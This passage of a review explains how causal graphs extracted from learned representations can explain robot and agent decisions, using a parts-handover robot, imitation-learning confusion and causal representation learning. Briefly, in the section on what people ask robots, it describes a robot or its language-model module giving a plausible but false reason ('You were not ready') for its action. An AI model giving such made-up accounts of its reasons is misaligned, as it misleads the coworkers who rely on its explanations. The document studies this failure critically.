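# Causal graphs extracted from learned representations as explanations for people who work with robots and AI agents

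## Causal graphs, learned representations and the explanation a coworker needs

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes stand for quantities and whose arrows run from each direct cause to the quantity it affects. Epidemiologists use such graphs to distinguish what a treatment would change from what is merely correlated with it. Some researchers in robotics and machine learning want to use them to explain what a machine did. A robot or software agent that learned its behaviour through training has many internal variables that no engineer chose or labelled. The researchers propose to find the causal structure among those variables, draw it as a graph, label the nodes in words, and use the result to answer questions from a person who works beside the machine.

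### Variables, arrows and interventions

Hellström (2021), in *The relevance of causation in robotics*, illustrates the distinction between correlation and causation with an ice-cream shop. During a hot summer month, the owner notices that sales go up on days when electricity consumption is high. Switching on every lamp in the shop would not sell more ice cream, because outdoor temperature drives both sales and consumption. Heat brings in customers and makes the air conditioning work harder. The causal graph therefore has arrows from temperature to consumption and from temperature to sales. It has no arrow from consumption to sales, which means that changing consumption alone would not change sales.

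Temperature is a causal variable in this graph: a quantity that could change on its own and whose change alters other quantities. Each variable also comes with a rule for how its causes produce it. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write this rule, the structural equation, as

X := f(PA, U)

where PA stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in the graph), U for everything else that influences it, usually under the name of noise, and f for a fixed function. The sign := marks an assignment. The right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and the equation does not run backwards.

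An intervention sets or alters a variable from outside. Formally, it replaces that variable's structural equation and leaves the others unchanged. The notation do(X = x) means replacing the whole right-hand side of X's equation with a constant x, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. A "soft" intervention changes only the function or the noise. In the shop, switching on all the lamps is do(consumption = high), which cuts the arrow from temperature to consumption and removes the correlation between consumption and sales.

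Observation alone often can't establish which arrows belong in a causal graph. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Without further assumptions, no amount of data on storks and births can show which graph is right, because all three can produce exactly the same statistics.

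### A robot that hands over parts

Take a robot arm that passes parts to a worker at an assembly bench. A lamp (L) lights up when a part is due. The lamp prompts the worker to get ready (R), and a ready worker usually holds out a hand in a yellow glove, which the robot's camera picks up (G). In the workplace, then, the causal graph runs L → R → G. The robot learned from past handovers to release the part (H) when the glove is in view. As structural equations:

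L := U_L  
R := f_R(L, U_R)  
G := f_G(R, U_G)  
H := G

The handover's success depends on R, because a worker who is not ready will drop the part or leave it hanging. The robot's decision depends on G.

Suppose the worker is ready but a crate hides the glove, so the robot waits. The worker asks why, and the robot replies, "You were not ready." This is false, and the worker knows it. On another day the worker is not ready, the glove is again out of sight, and the robot gives the same reply. The reply is now true, and readiness is causally upstream of the decision, but it still doesn't explain why the robot waited. The robot would have released the part to the same unready worker if it had seen a glove. "I could not see your glove" would have been the right answer on both days, and the worker could have acted on it.

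The example is simple, but the gap between readiness and its visible signs is a real engineering problem. *On-The-Go Robot-to-Human Handovers with a Mobile Manipulator* (2022), about a robot that passes objects without stopping, assumes that the receiver is always paying attention. It lists this as a limitation, since in real settings the robot would need to detect whether the person is ready. *Robot to Human Object Handover using Vision and Joint Torque Sensor Modalities* (2022) describes a robot that looks for the person's body, eye gaze and hands to confirm readiness. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (2022) reviews 2013 work by Grigore and colleagues, who significantly raised the success rate by including head orientation and gaze in the robot's decision. In these systems, gaze and posture are visible signs of readiness, as the yellow glove is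 in the example. Readiness itself is a latent variable, which the robot has to infer because no sensor measures it directly.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels and states that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Some invented numbers for the handover illustrate why. Suppose the worker is ready half the time, and shows the glove on 80 per cent of occasions when ready and 20 per cent when not.

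Seeing, or association, concerns what one observation implies about another, written P(y | x). If the camera shows a glove, the probability that the worker is ready is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent. The glove is good evidence of readiness, so a robot trained on a log of past handovers will do well by relying on it.

Doing, or intervention, concerns what happens if somebody changes a variable, written P(y | do(x)). Hanging a spare glove on a hook in front of the camera is an example, do(G = 1). It cuts the arrow from readiness to glove, so the probability that the worker is ready falls back to 50 per cent. The robot now offers the part every time, but half the time the worker isn't ready to take it. A log of ten million ordinary handovers would still give 80 per cent. To find the 50 per cent figure, an analyst needs either the hook experiment or a causal graph that shows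 which way the arrow points.

Imagining, or counterfactual reasoning, means working out what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Pearl writes it as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that in fact they were x′ and y′. On Tuesday morning the worker was not ready, no glove showed, and the robot waited. Would it have released the part had the worker been ready? Across all mornings a ready worker shows the glove 80 per cent of the time, but what happened on Tuesday is evidence about the noise in the glove's equation. The crate may have been in the way, for example, in which case readiness would have changed nothing. The rates for ready and unready workers are not enough to determine the answer. Suppose the noise has 100 equally likely states, and an unready worker would show no glove in 80 of them and a ready worker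 would show none in 20. If all 20 are among the 80, the probability that the robot would have released the part on Tuesday is 60 in 80, or 75 per cent. If none are, it is 100 per cent. Calculating a single figure requires the full structural equation, including the noise, so Schölkopf and colleagues reserve counterfactuals for models that contain such equations and exclude graphs with only probabilities attached.

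"Why did you wait?" is usually a question of this last kind, since it compares what the robot did with what it would have done had something been different. Pearl's 2018 complaint that machine learning operated almost entirely at the level of seeing was too sweeping for systems that learn by acting. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), which reproduces his hierarchy, puts multi-armed bandits (programs that learn by trying out options and recording the reward) at the level of doing. But the handover robot intervenes only on H. It doesn't set the lamp, the worker's readiness or the glove in its ordinary work, so it may never learn to tell them apart from experience.

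### Why the variables inside a network have no names

In the example, someone has already described the situation in terms of a lamp, a worker's readiness and a glove. The robot receives pixels instead. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and no single number represents the glove. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a new number from earlier ones, and the last layer outputs an action. The intermediate numbers that a trained network computes from its input and uses to produce its output are its learned representation.

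Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units so that the network's output scores better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Scoring a network on successful handovers does not push it to set aside one unit for the glove, and training does not label anything inside the network.

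An engineer also can't simply label the units one at a time afterwards, because individual units often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the leading explanation, superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has units by representing each feature as a direction across many units. For example, training can place three features, such as glove, crate and sleeve, 120 degrees apart in the plane spanned by two units, so that each unit responds to at least two of them. The network may well represent the glove, then, without having a particular unit for it. This works as long as the features seldom occur together, because they interfere when they do.

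Schölkopf and colleagues note that work on causation usually takes the causal variables as given. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that a robot observes only low-level quantities such as pixels, so it has to form the variables as well as find the causal links between them. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) distinguishes three tasks. Causal discovery looks for the graph that connects measured variables. Causal reasoning uses an existing model to answer questions. Causal representation learning tries to infer a few high-level variables, and the relations between them, from many low-level numbers. Explaining a trained agent by examining its internals resembles this last task, except that the low-level numbers include those inside the agent.

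### What people ask a robot

In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) imagine a person who asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The person might ask what the robot is doing, how that will get them a cold drink, and why it chose this way. The robot can answer that it is fetching a bottle from the pantry, that it will add ice, and that the person's brother drank the cold one this morning. Sakai and Nagai think causal chains can answer the "how" question, and they regard the "why" question as probably the hardest and most important of the three.

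People who don't study explanation have somewhat different priorities from those who do. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 participants short videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robot. Questions about simple details of what the robot had done were the most common, at 21.4 per cent. Why-questions made up 9.8 per cent, and participants gave them the second-lowest average importance of the 12 categories. They rated questions about how the robot would cope with difficulties and make sure it acted correctly as the most important. The participants were recruited online and asked about household tasks, so the proportions may not carry over to a factory, where people work close to the robot.

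A causal graph could help answer questions about reasons, decisions and hypothetical trouble, which together make up about 21 per cent of the collection. One graph could serve for all three. It is no help with many of the other questions, such as what the robot put in the salad or how much charge it has, which a log and a battery gauge can answer. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) take up the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. They also sort robot questions by Pearl's levels, placing "how am I going to do it?" under doing and "why did I do this instead of that?" under imagining. In a graph, the causal history of an action is the set of paths that lead into it. To answer a what-if question, one sets a node to the hypothetical value and follows the arrows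 out of it.

A language model can also produce a fluent answer without any of this. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a robot's question-answering module may make up its answers if it has no access to the robot's decision-making. Such a module might well produce "You were not ready", because that is what a human colleague would have meant by waiting.

Researchers already use a more modest kind of causal graph to explain trained agents. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) applies it to agents that play MicroRTS, a small strategy game. Experts chose the nodes, which are counts of units such as the agent's own ranged fighters or the enemy's barracks. The program replays games, estimates how far each count influences the next change in every other count after adjusting for the rest, and draws an arrow where the estimate's 95 per cent range excludes zero. Because people chose the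 nodes, each one is readable, but the graph omits anything the agent responds to that the experts did not think of. In the handover, experts might easily have listed readiness and left out the glove. Looking inside the network is an attempt to find such missing factors.

### Five premises

The full proposal, in which the graph comes out of the agent's own representation, rests on five claims.

1. The agent has internal causal variables. Somewhere in the handover robot's network there is a quantity for "glove in view" that an experimenter could change on its own, with an effect on what the robot does. The network might instead spread the decision over thousands of small influences that do not add up to any such quantity.

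2. Researchers can recover the graph that connects these variables. This is far from automatic. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, state that nobody can learn high-level causal variables and their graph from raw data such as pixels by observation alone, and prove that it becomes possible, under mild assumptions, with pairs of samples from before and after an intervention.

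3. The recovered graph is the one the agent acts on. An explanation that meets this condition is faithful: it cites what in fact produced the action. Barez and colleagues caution that the internal mechanisms researchers extract from networks may cover only part of the computation behind a behaviour.

4. People can name its nodes. An internal variable needs a description that a person can read and check, such as "yellow glove in the lower half of the image". Some may not have one. Barez and colleagues cite recent doubts about whether every meaningful computation in a network has a faithful description in ordinary language.

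5. The named graph helps the person. The worker who hears about the glove should predict the robot better, or move the crate, or at least stop trusting it to notice readiness. A correct graph with 400 nodes would do none of this for somebody holding a gearbox.

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. The explanation "You were not ready" uses a good name for a real variable and comes from a correct graph of the workplace. It fails only on faithfulness, because the worker was asking about the robot's decision, and the graph L → R → G describes the world around the robot.

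## Which graph is meant: the world's, the agent's beliefs or its decision process

The explanation "You were not ready" came from a graph that was correct but described the wrong thing. A paper that offers a causal explanation of a robot may contain any of three causal graphs. The environment graph describes the world in which the robot acts. The belief graph describes that world as the robot's own model represents it, whether or not the model is right. The decision graph describes the variables inside the robot that produce its action.

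### Three graphs of one handover

Drawing all three graphs requires two additions to the handover example. One is a variable S for success, meaning that the worker takes the part without dropping it. The other is a predictor, a second network that engineers trained on the log of the robot's past releases to forecast S. The predictor's forecasts go to a supervisor's screen, but the rule that releases the part does not use them.

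The environment graph contains L → R → G and R → S ← H, the latter because a handover succeeds if the worker is ready and the robot lets go.

The belief graph consists of L → G and L → S ← H. Readiness is missing because no sensor measures it. The glove has no arrow to success because the robot has only released parts with a glove in view, so the predictor had no releases without a glove for comparison. The log does contain releases with the lamp on and with it off. Those with the lamp on went better, so the lamp stands in for readiness in the robot's model.

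The decision graph is camera image → g → H, where g is a quantity inside the network that rises when the image contains something like a yellow glove. Unlike G, which is a fact about the bench, g is a fact about the robot, so a yellow rag could raise it with no glove present. The equation H := G was shorthand for this chain.

Suppose the lamp's bulb has burnt out. The worker knows the schedule and is ready anyway, but a crate hides the glove, and the robot waits. The worker might have three questions.

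| Question | Environment graph | Belief graph | Decision graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it let go now, would I catch the part? | Yes, because you are ready | No, because the lamp is dark | Has no node for catching |
| What does the robot's model predict if it lets go? | A catch | A drop | Has no node for catching |
| What would make it let go? | Nothing seems to be missing | Mending the lamp | Showing the glove |

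The correct answers are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. A worker who used the belief graph to answer the last question would call an electrician, and the robot would still be waiting behind the crate.

A belief belongs in the decision graph only if the action depends on it. If the engineers had connected the predictor to the release rule, predicted success would be between the image and H in that graph, and the state of the lamp could affect the robot's choice. An agent may also act without a belief graph, since a rule such as "release when g is high" needs no model of the bench. The later discussion of extraction covers theorems about when a capable agent must have a belief graph.

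### A car that brakes because its brake light is on

The decision graph can be badly wrong even when every test score looks good. The standard example comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the network to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that turns on when the driver brakes, and the network that receives the full image has learned to brake when the light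 is on. The arrow runs from braking to the light in the environment graph, but from the light to braking in this network's decision graph. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network doesn't get the signal it learned to brake on.

To see why ordinary testing misses the mistake, let A^t be the expert's action at time t and X^t the observed variables. Only some of these variables cause the action, but all of them depend on the previous state and action, Z^t = [X^(t−1), A^(t−1)], so variables that don't influence the expert can still be correlated with what the expert does next. A network that relies on them scores well on any recording of the expert, including recordings held back from training. Once the network drives, its own actions generate Z^t and the correlation changes. To be robust, the network would need p(A^t | do(X^t)), which describes what the expert would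 do if somebody set the variables from outside. Switching the brake light on by hand, for example, would not make the expert brake.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five control tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In the three Atari games, they displayed it as a small digit in the corner of the screen. The extra information hurt performance. On the first three tasks they plotted, networks that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match networks that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the digit predicted the expert's moves better than the one without it but scored lower when it played.

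De Haan and colleagues also cite a more realistic case, driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it then drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of the same confusion. That seems slightly overstated, because the collision counts vary widely and a history of positions gives the network other information besides a clue to the last action.

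To fix this, they look for the expert's decision graph. Each of the n observed variables either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2^n candidate graphs. They train one network that can run with any subset of the variables switched off. They then try different subsets in the environment and compare their scores, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. On two simpler tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of trial runs were enough to find the correct causes. In Pong, the program kept the variables that encode the ball and paddles and discarded those that encode the digit.

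*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these environments were simplified and had a misleading variable added on purpose, and focuses on the common case of a network copying its own last action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do without both the expert and the score by varying the system's starting state, though again on two small control problems.

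The handover robot has a mild form of the same fault. If the demonstrators released parts when the worker was ready, readiness caused their action, but the robot learned to respond to one of the effects of readiness instead. "I braked for the pedestrian" and "I waited because you weren't ready" are true of the expert but false of the imitator, and good scores on recorded demonstrations can't reveal that they are false.

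### Explainers that draw the world

Many systems that offer causal explanations of agents draw a graph of the environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) gives one of the most fully developed versions, for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. Its method learns the graph from data, whereas earlier action influence models needed an expert to supply it.

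They start from a list of named variables. On one side are the state and action now, and on the other are the next state and certain outcomes, such as a crash. Every arrow runs from the present side to the next, so time settles its direction. The program draws an arrow from input u_i to output v_j if the two remain statistically dependent once all the other inputs are known:

u_i → v_j exactly when u_i and v_j are dependent given u_(−i)

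This works only if the list includes every common cause. If a handover log included releases to bare hands but no measurement of readiness, the test would draw an arrow from glove to success. Releasing an object to a glove on a hook would show that the arrow is false.

A small network for each output then predicts that output's next value from its parents in the graph. The network's attention weights depend on the action and estimate how much each parent matters when the agent takes that action. To explain a choice, the program simulates several steps ahead with the model and the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and keeps every path that ends in a reward to form a causal chain. In a test environment with deliberate spurious correlations, the method recovered 99.3 per cent of the true dependencies, compared with 97.0 per cent for learning a separate graph for each action and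 90.0 per cent for attention without the causal graph.

In one demonstration, Yu and colleagues collected 150,000 samples of an already trained policy's behaviour in a simulated lunar lander and learned the graph from them. The graph shows that firing the engines changes the lander's velocities, which change its angle and its distance from the target. This explains what firing the engines is good for, but not what the policy responded to, because the policy never used the graph. Yu and colleagues conflate the two at one point. The program found no causes for the variable "resting on the ground", which they attribute to the policy giving too few opportunities to reveal any. They then conclude that resting is not an important consideration in the policy, but a gap in the data about the world can't establish that.

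Their other demonstration, a StarCraft II task in which the agent must produce as many marines as possible, comes closer to a belief graph, because the agent learned its policy partly from the model's simulations. In its explanatory chain, supply depots allow the agent to build barracks and support more marines. The graph has no arrow from workers to money, although in the game more workers bring in more money. This is wrong about the game, but it may accurately reflect what the agent's model contains. Yu and colleagues attribute the missing arrow to too little experience of building workers. They also argue that using one model for training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This is only partly convincing, because a separate policy network chooses the actions and may have learned something different from the model.

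Newer systems follow the same pattern. Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, learn the dynamics and rewards of a simulated mobile-phone network and extract causal chains from them. The system in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a model of the environment alongside the policy, and the paper reports that its explanations vary 82 per cent less between similar states than random ones do. But random explanations are a weak baseline, and a stable description of the world can still explain a decision wrongly. The system in *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is harder to classify. It assumes no particular causal graph, but samples alternative futures from a predictive model and ranks the causes of a decision, so what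 it explains depends on whether the agent itself uses that model.

### Explainers that draw the computation

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, draw a decision graph. Their method is for agents that plan with a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such step. The planner works out the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it:

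V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The planner then chooses the action with the highest value.

Suppose the handover robot worked this way, with a reward of 10 for a successful handover, −20 for a dropped part and 0 for waiting. If the robot believes the worker is ready with probability q, releasing the part is worth 10q − 20(1 − q). With the rates from the earlier example, q is 0.8 when a glove is visible, so releasing is worth 4 and the robot releases the part. Without a visible glove, q is 0.2 and releasing is worth −14, so the robot waits. The robot's belief about the worker is a node in its decision graph. In the case without a glove, the robot would release the part if q were raised to 0.7, or if q stayed at 0.2 and the reward for a dropped part were −2.

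Nashed and colleagues find such causes in four steps.

1. They build a causal graph from the parts of the decision process. One version runs from facts about the current state to the action. Another runs from rewards and transition probabilities, through the values of states, to the action.
2. They convert it into a layered graph, in which every arrow leads from one layer to the next and the action is in the last layer. If the states form loops, the program cuts some arrows, which makes the graph an approximation.
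3. They remove the nodes and arrows that have no bearing on the question.
4. An algorithm works back from the action, one layer at a time, and collects the sets of variables that caused it.

A set of variables counts as a cause if changing it would have changed the action, possibly after some other variables had changed, and if its actual values were enough to produce the action whether or not those others had changed. In the basic definition, its responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other variables that have to change first. If the glove is hidden and the arm has overheated, and either alone would make the robot wait, the robot will keep waiting until the glove is shown and the arm cools. For each cause, k is 1, so its responsibility is 1/2.

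*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, applies the method to a robot that moves around a grid and can break down or stop for repairs. When the robot loses 1 point for a repair, the rewards at two of the four goals cause it to turn left at a fork. When it gains 2 points for a repair, only one of those two rewards does, because the robot now plans to stay at a repair point and collect the 2 points repeatedly. This change shows that the objective was badly chosen, which a map of the grid would not show.

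The 2022 paper also reports a study in which 189 people from the United States and Canada watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well these would help someone understand the car. Four explanations came from the paper's causal method and three from older rules of thumb. Two causal explanations tied for first, one citing the current state and the other citing likely future states. A rule-of-thumb explanation that also cited the current state came next, followed by the causal explanations based on rewards and on transition probabilities. The other two rule-of-thumb explanations came last. The differences in this order were significant at p < 0.0001.

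Within each kind of information that both approaches covered, people preferred the causal version. But the kind of information mattered too, since a rule of thumb about the current state beat two of the causal explanations. People may also have preferred the causal version simply because it sometimes gave more detail. In one clip, the older method's explanation for moving right was that the car was in the left lane, while the causal explanation added that a collision was two seconds away and the right lane was empty.

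In a second study, with roughly 200 participants, people in the role of driver and people in the role of passenger rated explanations about future states differently (p = 0.0053). Their ratings of the other three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly. Nashed and colleagues leave to future work whether explanations improve people's understanding of the planner or their work alongside it.

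The method benefits from a planner's explicit, labelled rewards and probabilities, which a trained robot usually lacks. Nashed and colleagues point out that a network trained by reinforcement learning does not represent them explicitly. Their algorithm can still vary such a network's inputs and record which ones change the action. This gives the two ends of the decision graph, the image and H, but not the g between them.

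### Graphs of what usually comes next

A policy graph looks similar, but its nodes are states and its arrows are observed transitions between them. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) build one by watching an agent from outside. They divide situations into a finite set of states, then count how often the agent takes each action in each state, P(a | s), and how often each new state follows, P(s′ | a, s). A user can propose a goal, and the program calculates the probability that the agent will reach it from its current state. If that probability exceeds a threshold the user sets, the program attributes the goal to the agent as an intention.

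An arrow here means "was followed by". Suppose the log shows the handover robot releasing a part in 70 of 100 moments with the lamp on and in 10 of 100 with it off. A policy graph that records only the lamp will reproduce those frequencies accurately. Yet if somebody hid the lamp from the camera while the worker could still see it, the robot would release just as many parts, because its decision doesn't depend on the lamp. The counts don't show what would happen under such a change. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also acknowledge that the goals have limits, since an agent may have no explicit intentions, but they defend attributing intentions to it as useful.

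### Which graph a coworker needs

A policy graph may be enough to predict what the robot will do on an ordinary day, and a worker who has done 500 handovers already has something like one in mind. But if the factory switches to blue gloves, the log has no counts for them, and the environment graph doesn't indicate a problem, because glove colour doesn't affect whether anyone is ready. Only the decision graph, which has a node for yellow, shows that the robot will stop handing over parts. The worker still needs some knowledge of the environment, such as when the crates arrive, to predict what the camera will capture.

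Correcting the robot takes both the decision graph and the environment graph, because the fault is a mismatch between them. The decision graph shows that the release depends on a patch of yellow, while success in the environment graph depends on the worker's readiness. The worker can move the crate today, and an engineer can add gaze or posture to the robot's inputs later. If the robot uses a planner, the belief graph matters too. A robot that waits too often may underestimate how often workers are ready or penalize a dropped part too heavily. These faults need different repairs, but a worker can't tell which one is present by watching the robot wait.

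People who want to learn the task need the environment graph. A trainee who studied the handover robot's decision graph would conclude that parts should be handed to gloves. An unlabelled belief graph is riskier still, because it looks like a description of the world. A novice who mistook the StarCraft agent's belief graph for a guide to the game would see no economic reason to build workers. An experienced player who knew that the graph showed the agent's model would see what the agent had not yet learned.

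## Finding causal variables in a learned representation

The handover example assumed that the robot's network contains a quantity g for the glove. In a real network, an engineer would have to find which combinations of unlabelled numbers behave like single causal variables.

This is a problem for causal representation learning. In its standard form, a few causal variables C1, …, CK influence one another according to an unknown graph, and together they determine what a camera records:

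X = m(C1, …, CK)

The researcher has only the images X and does not know the variables, their graph, or the mixing function m that produces the images. The usual approach is to train a network, called an encoder, to turn each image into a short list of numbers, in the hope that each number tracks one of the original variables.

These variables describe the environment. They reveal something about the robot's own processing only if the robot acts on the encoder's output or the researcher applies the method to the numbers inside the robot's network instead of to images.

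### Which differences are harmless

Nothing in an image indicates which variable should come first in a list, or whether to measure it in centimetres or inches. A definition of success has to ignore such differences. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, call a model identifiable if every other model that gives the data the same probabilities differs from it in only two respects: the order of the variables, and a separate invertible function for each of them. Every recovered variable then has the form

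Ĉ_i = T_i(C_π(i))

where π reorders the list and T_i is an invertible function of one true variable, such as a change of units.

Suppose the true variables are the glove's position along the bench and the brightness of the lamp. An encoder succeeds if it outputs the brightness first and then the position in inches from the far end. If it instead outputs position plus brightness and position minus brightness, it has failed, even though anyone could calculate the original values from those numbers. Dimming the lamp would change both numbers, so a person could not change either one on its own.

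### An arrow that observation can't find

Brehmer and colleagues' statement that observation alone is not enough has a short demonstration. Let Z1 be the worker's position along the bench and Z2 the position of the glove, which is the worker's position plus however far they reach to the side:

Z1 := N1  
Z2 := Z1 + N2

N1 and N2 are independent. If a worker stands at 30 cm and reaches 20 cm further along, the glove is at 50 cm. The graph has one arrow, Z1 → Z2, and the camera records X = m(Z1, Z2).

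Now take a second model, whose latent variables are N1 and N2 themselves, with no arrow between them. Give it the mixing function m′(a, b) = m(a, a + b). Then

m′(N1, N2) = m(N1, N1 + N2) = m(Z1, Z2) = X

In the case above, m′(30, 20) is the same image as m(30, 50). The second model produces each image as often as the first does, so no collection of images could be evidence for one model over the other.

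The difference between the two models matters. N2 equals Z2 − Z1, so it depends on two of the true variables, and one graph has an arrow where the other has none. The models also make different predictions about what would happen at the bench. If the worker hangs the glove on a hook at 50 cm and then steps 20 cm to the left, the glove stays at 50 cm. The second model predicts that it will move to 30 cm, because it treats the reach as fixed.

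The problem is general, although this example has only two variables and a simple sum. Lippe and colleagues cite a 1999 paper about it by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) cites the better-known 2019 work of Locatello and colleagues, who showed that recovery is impossible without supervision or further assumptions.

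### What an intervention adds

Suppose an experimenter picks spots on the bench at random and asks the worker to hold the glove at each one, regardless of where the worker is standing. This replaces the equation for Z2 with Z2 := M, where M is the random spot. If N1, N2 and M all have the same variance, the correlations between each model's latent variables are easy to calculate.

| | Before the intervention | After it |
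|---|---|---|
| First model (worker's position, glove's position) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Second model (worker's position, reach) | 0 | −0.71 |

In the first model, the intervention cuts the arrow and removes the correlation, as expected. In the second, it creates a correlation between two variables that had none, because a worker who stands further to the right now has to reach further to the left. Setting a single variable at random can't create such a correlation. If the experimenter knows that the instruction randomly set exactly one variable and cut it off from its causes, the second model is wrong.

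A weaker intervention, such as asking the worker to hold the glove 10 cm further along than usual, would not have distinguished the two models. It gives Z2 := Z1 + N2 + 10, which the second model can describe as a longer reach, still with no arrow. Telling the worker where to stand would not have helped either, because both models predict that the glove will follow. The experimenter has to intervene on the glove's position in a way that breaks its dependence on where the worker stands.

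Several groups have proved that causal variables can be identified with the right interventions. Gamella and colleagues list 2023 work by Squires and colleagues, and related work by von Kügelgen and colleagues, among the methods that rely on interventions. They describe a theorem by Buchholz and colleagues in more detail. It assumes that the structural equations are linear with Gaussian noise, and that the image is a fixed, possibly nonlinear function of the variables. It also requires a separate dataset for each variable, collected while intervening on that variable alone. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees recovery of both the variables and the graph, given unlimited data.

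Even with a guarantee, training can go wrong. Brehmer and colleagues point out that the variables and the graph are each hard to learn without the other. They therefore train a model that contains the causal structure only implicitly, and extract the graph afterwards. They tested this on synthetic data, including data from a simulated robot.

### Using the robot's own actions

Collecting one dataset per variable is hard in a workplace, particularly when nobody yet knows what the variables are. BISCUIT, the method of Lippe and colleagues, needs only recorded camera images and robot actions, without labels for which variables each action affected.

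The method assumes that each variable has two ways of behaving, one when the robot interacts with it and one when it doesn't. At time t, variable C_i depends on the variables at the previous moment and on a hidden switch:

I_i = f_i(A, C at time t − 1), which is either 0 or 1

where A is the robot's action. The previous state matters because the same arm movement hits a crate only if the crate is in the way.

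A two-way switch for each variable helps rule out representations that mix objects together. For example, suppose a crate and a tray each slide 10 cm when the robot touches them. Depending on what it touches, their average displacements are (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) or (10, 10). Each object has two possible averages, so one switch per object describes the data. An encoder that reported the sum and difference of the displacements would get averages of 0, 10 or 20 for the sum and −10, 0 or 10 for the difference. A two-way switch can't produce three values, so the mixed description doesn't fit. Without the switches, it would fit as well as the true one if both objects had Gaussian noise of equal size.

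The first of the theorem's two main conditions is that each variable has a distinct pattern of interactions. A variable's pattern is a row of zeros and ones that shows which actions affect it. No row can be all zeros or all ones, and no two rows can be identical or exact opposites. With n actions, this leaves 2^(n−1) − 1 usable patterns, so four actions are enough for seven variables and five for fifteen. In general, K variables need at least ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions, provided that what an action affects does not depend on the previous state. Lippe and colleagues compare this with an earlier method that needs at least 2K + 1 different settings, or 15 for seven variables.

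The second condition concerns how an interaction changes a variable. Let

Δ = log p(C_i | past, I_i = 1) − log p(C_i | past, I_i = 0)

Either Δ must curve as C_i varies, which happens if a touch changes the variable's spread as well as its average, or the effect of a touch must depend on the previous state in a different way for each variable. The second condition can still hold when the noise is Gaussian with a constant spread, where Δ is a straight line. Lippe and colleagues argue that moving objects commonly satisfy the second condition, since each object's path depends on its own speed and position.

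BISCUIT also makes assumptions that are easier to overlook. Different states of the world must produce different images, so that a single image determines every variable. There must be no hidden common causes beyond those in the model, and the variables must not affect one another within a time step. The last assumption makes the graph easy to draw once the variables are known, because every arrow runs from one time step to the next and conditional independence tests can find it. But it also excludes the arrow from the worker's position to the glove's position within one camera frame, so BISCUIT avoids the problem in the previous example instead of solving it.

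### BISCUIT's simulated robots

Lippe and colleagues first tested BISCUIT on pictures of coloured tiles, which a simulated arm could touch to reset the variables behind them. BISCUIT recovered the variables in systems with six and nine variables, even when they cut the number of different interactions to the theoretical minimum of four and five respectively.

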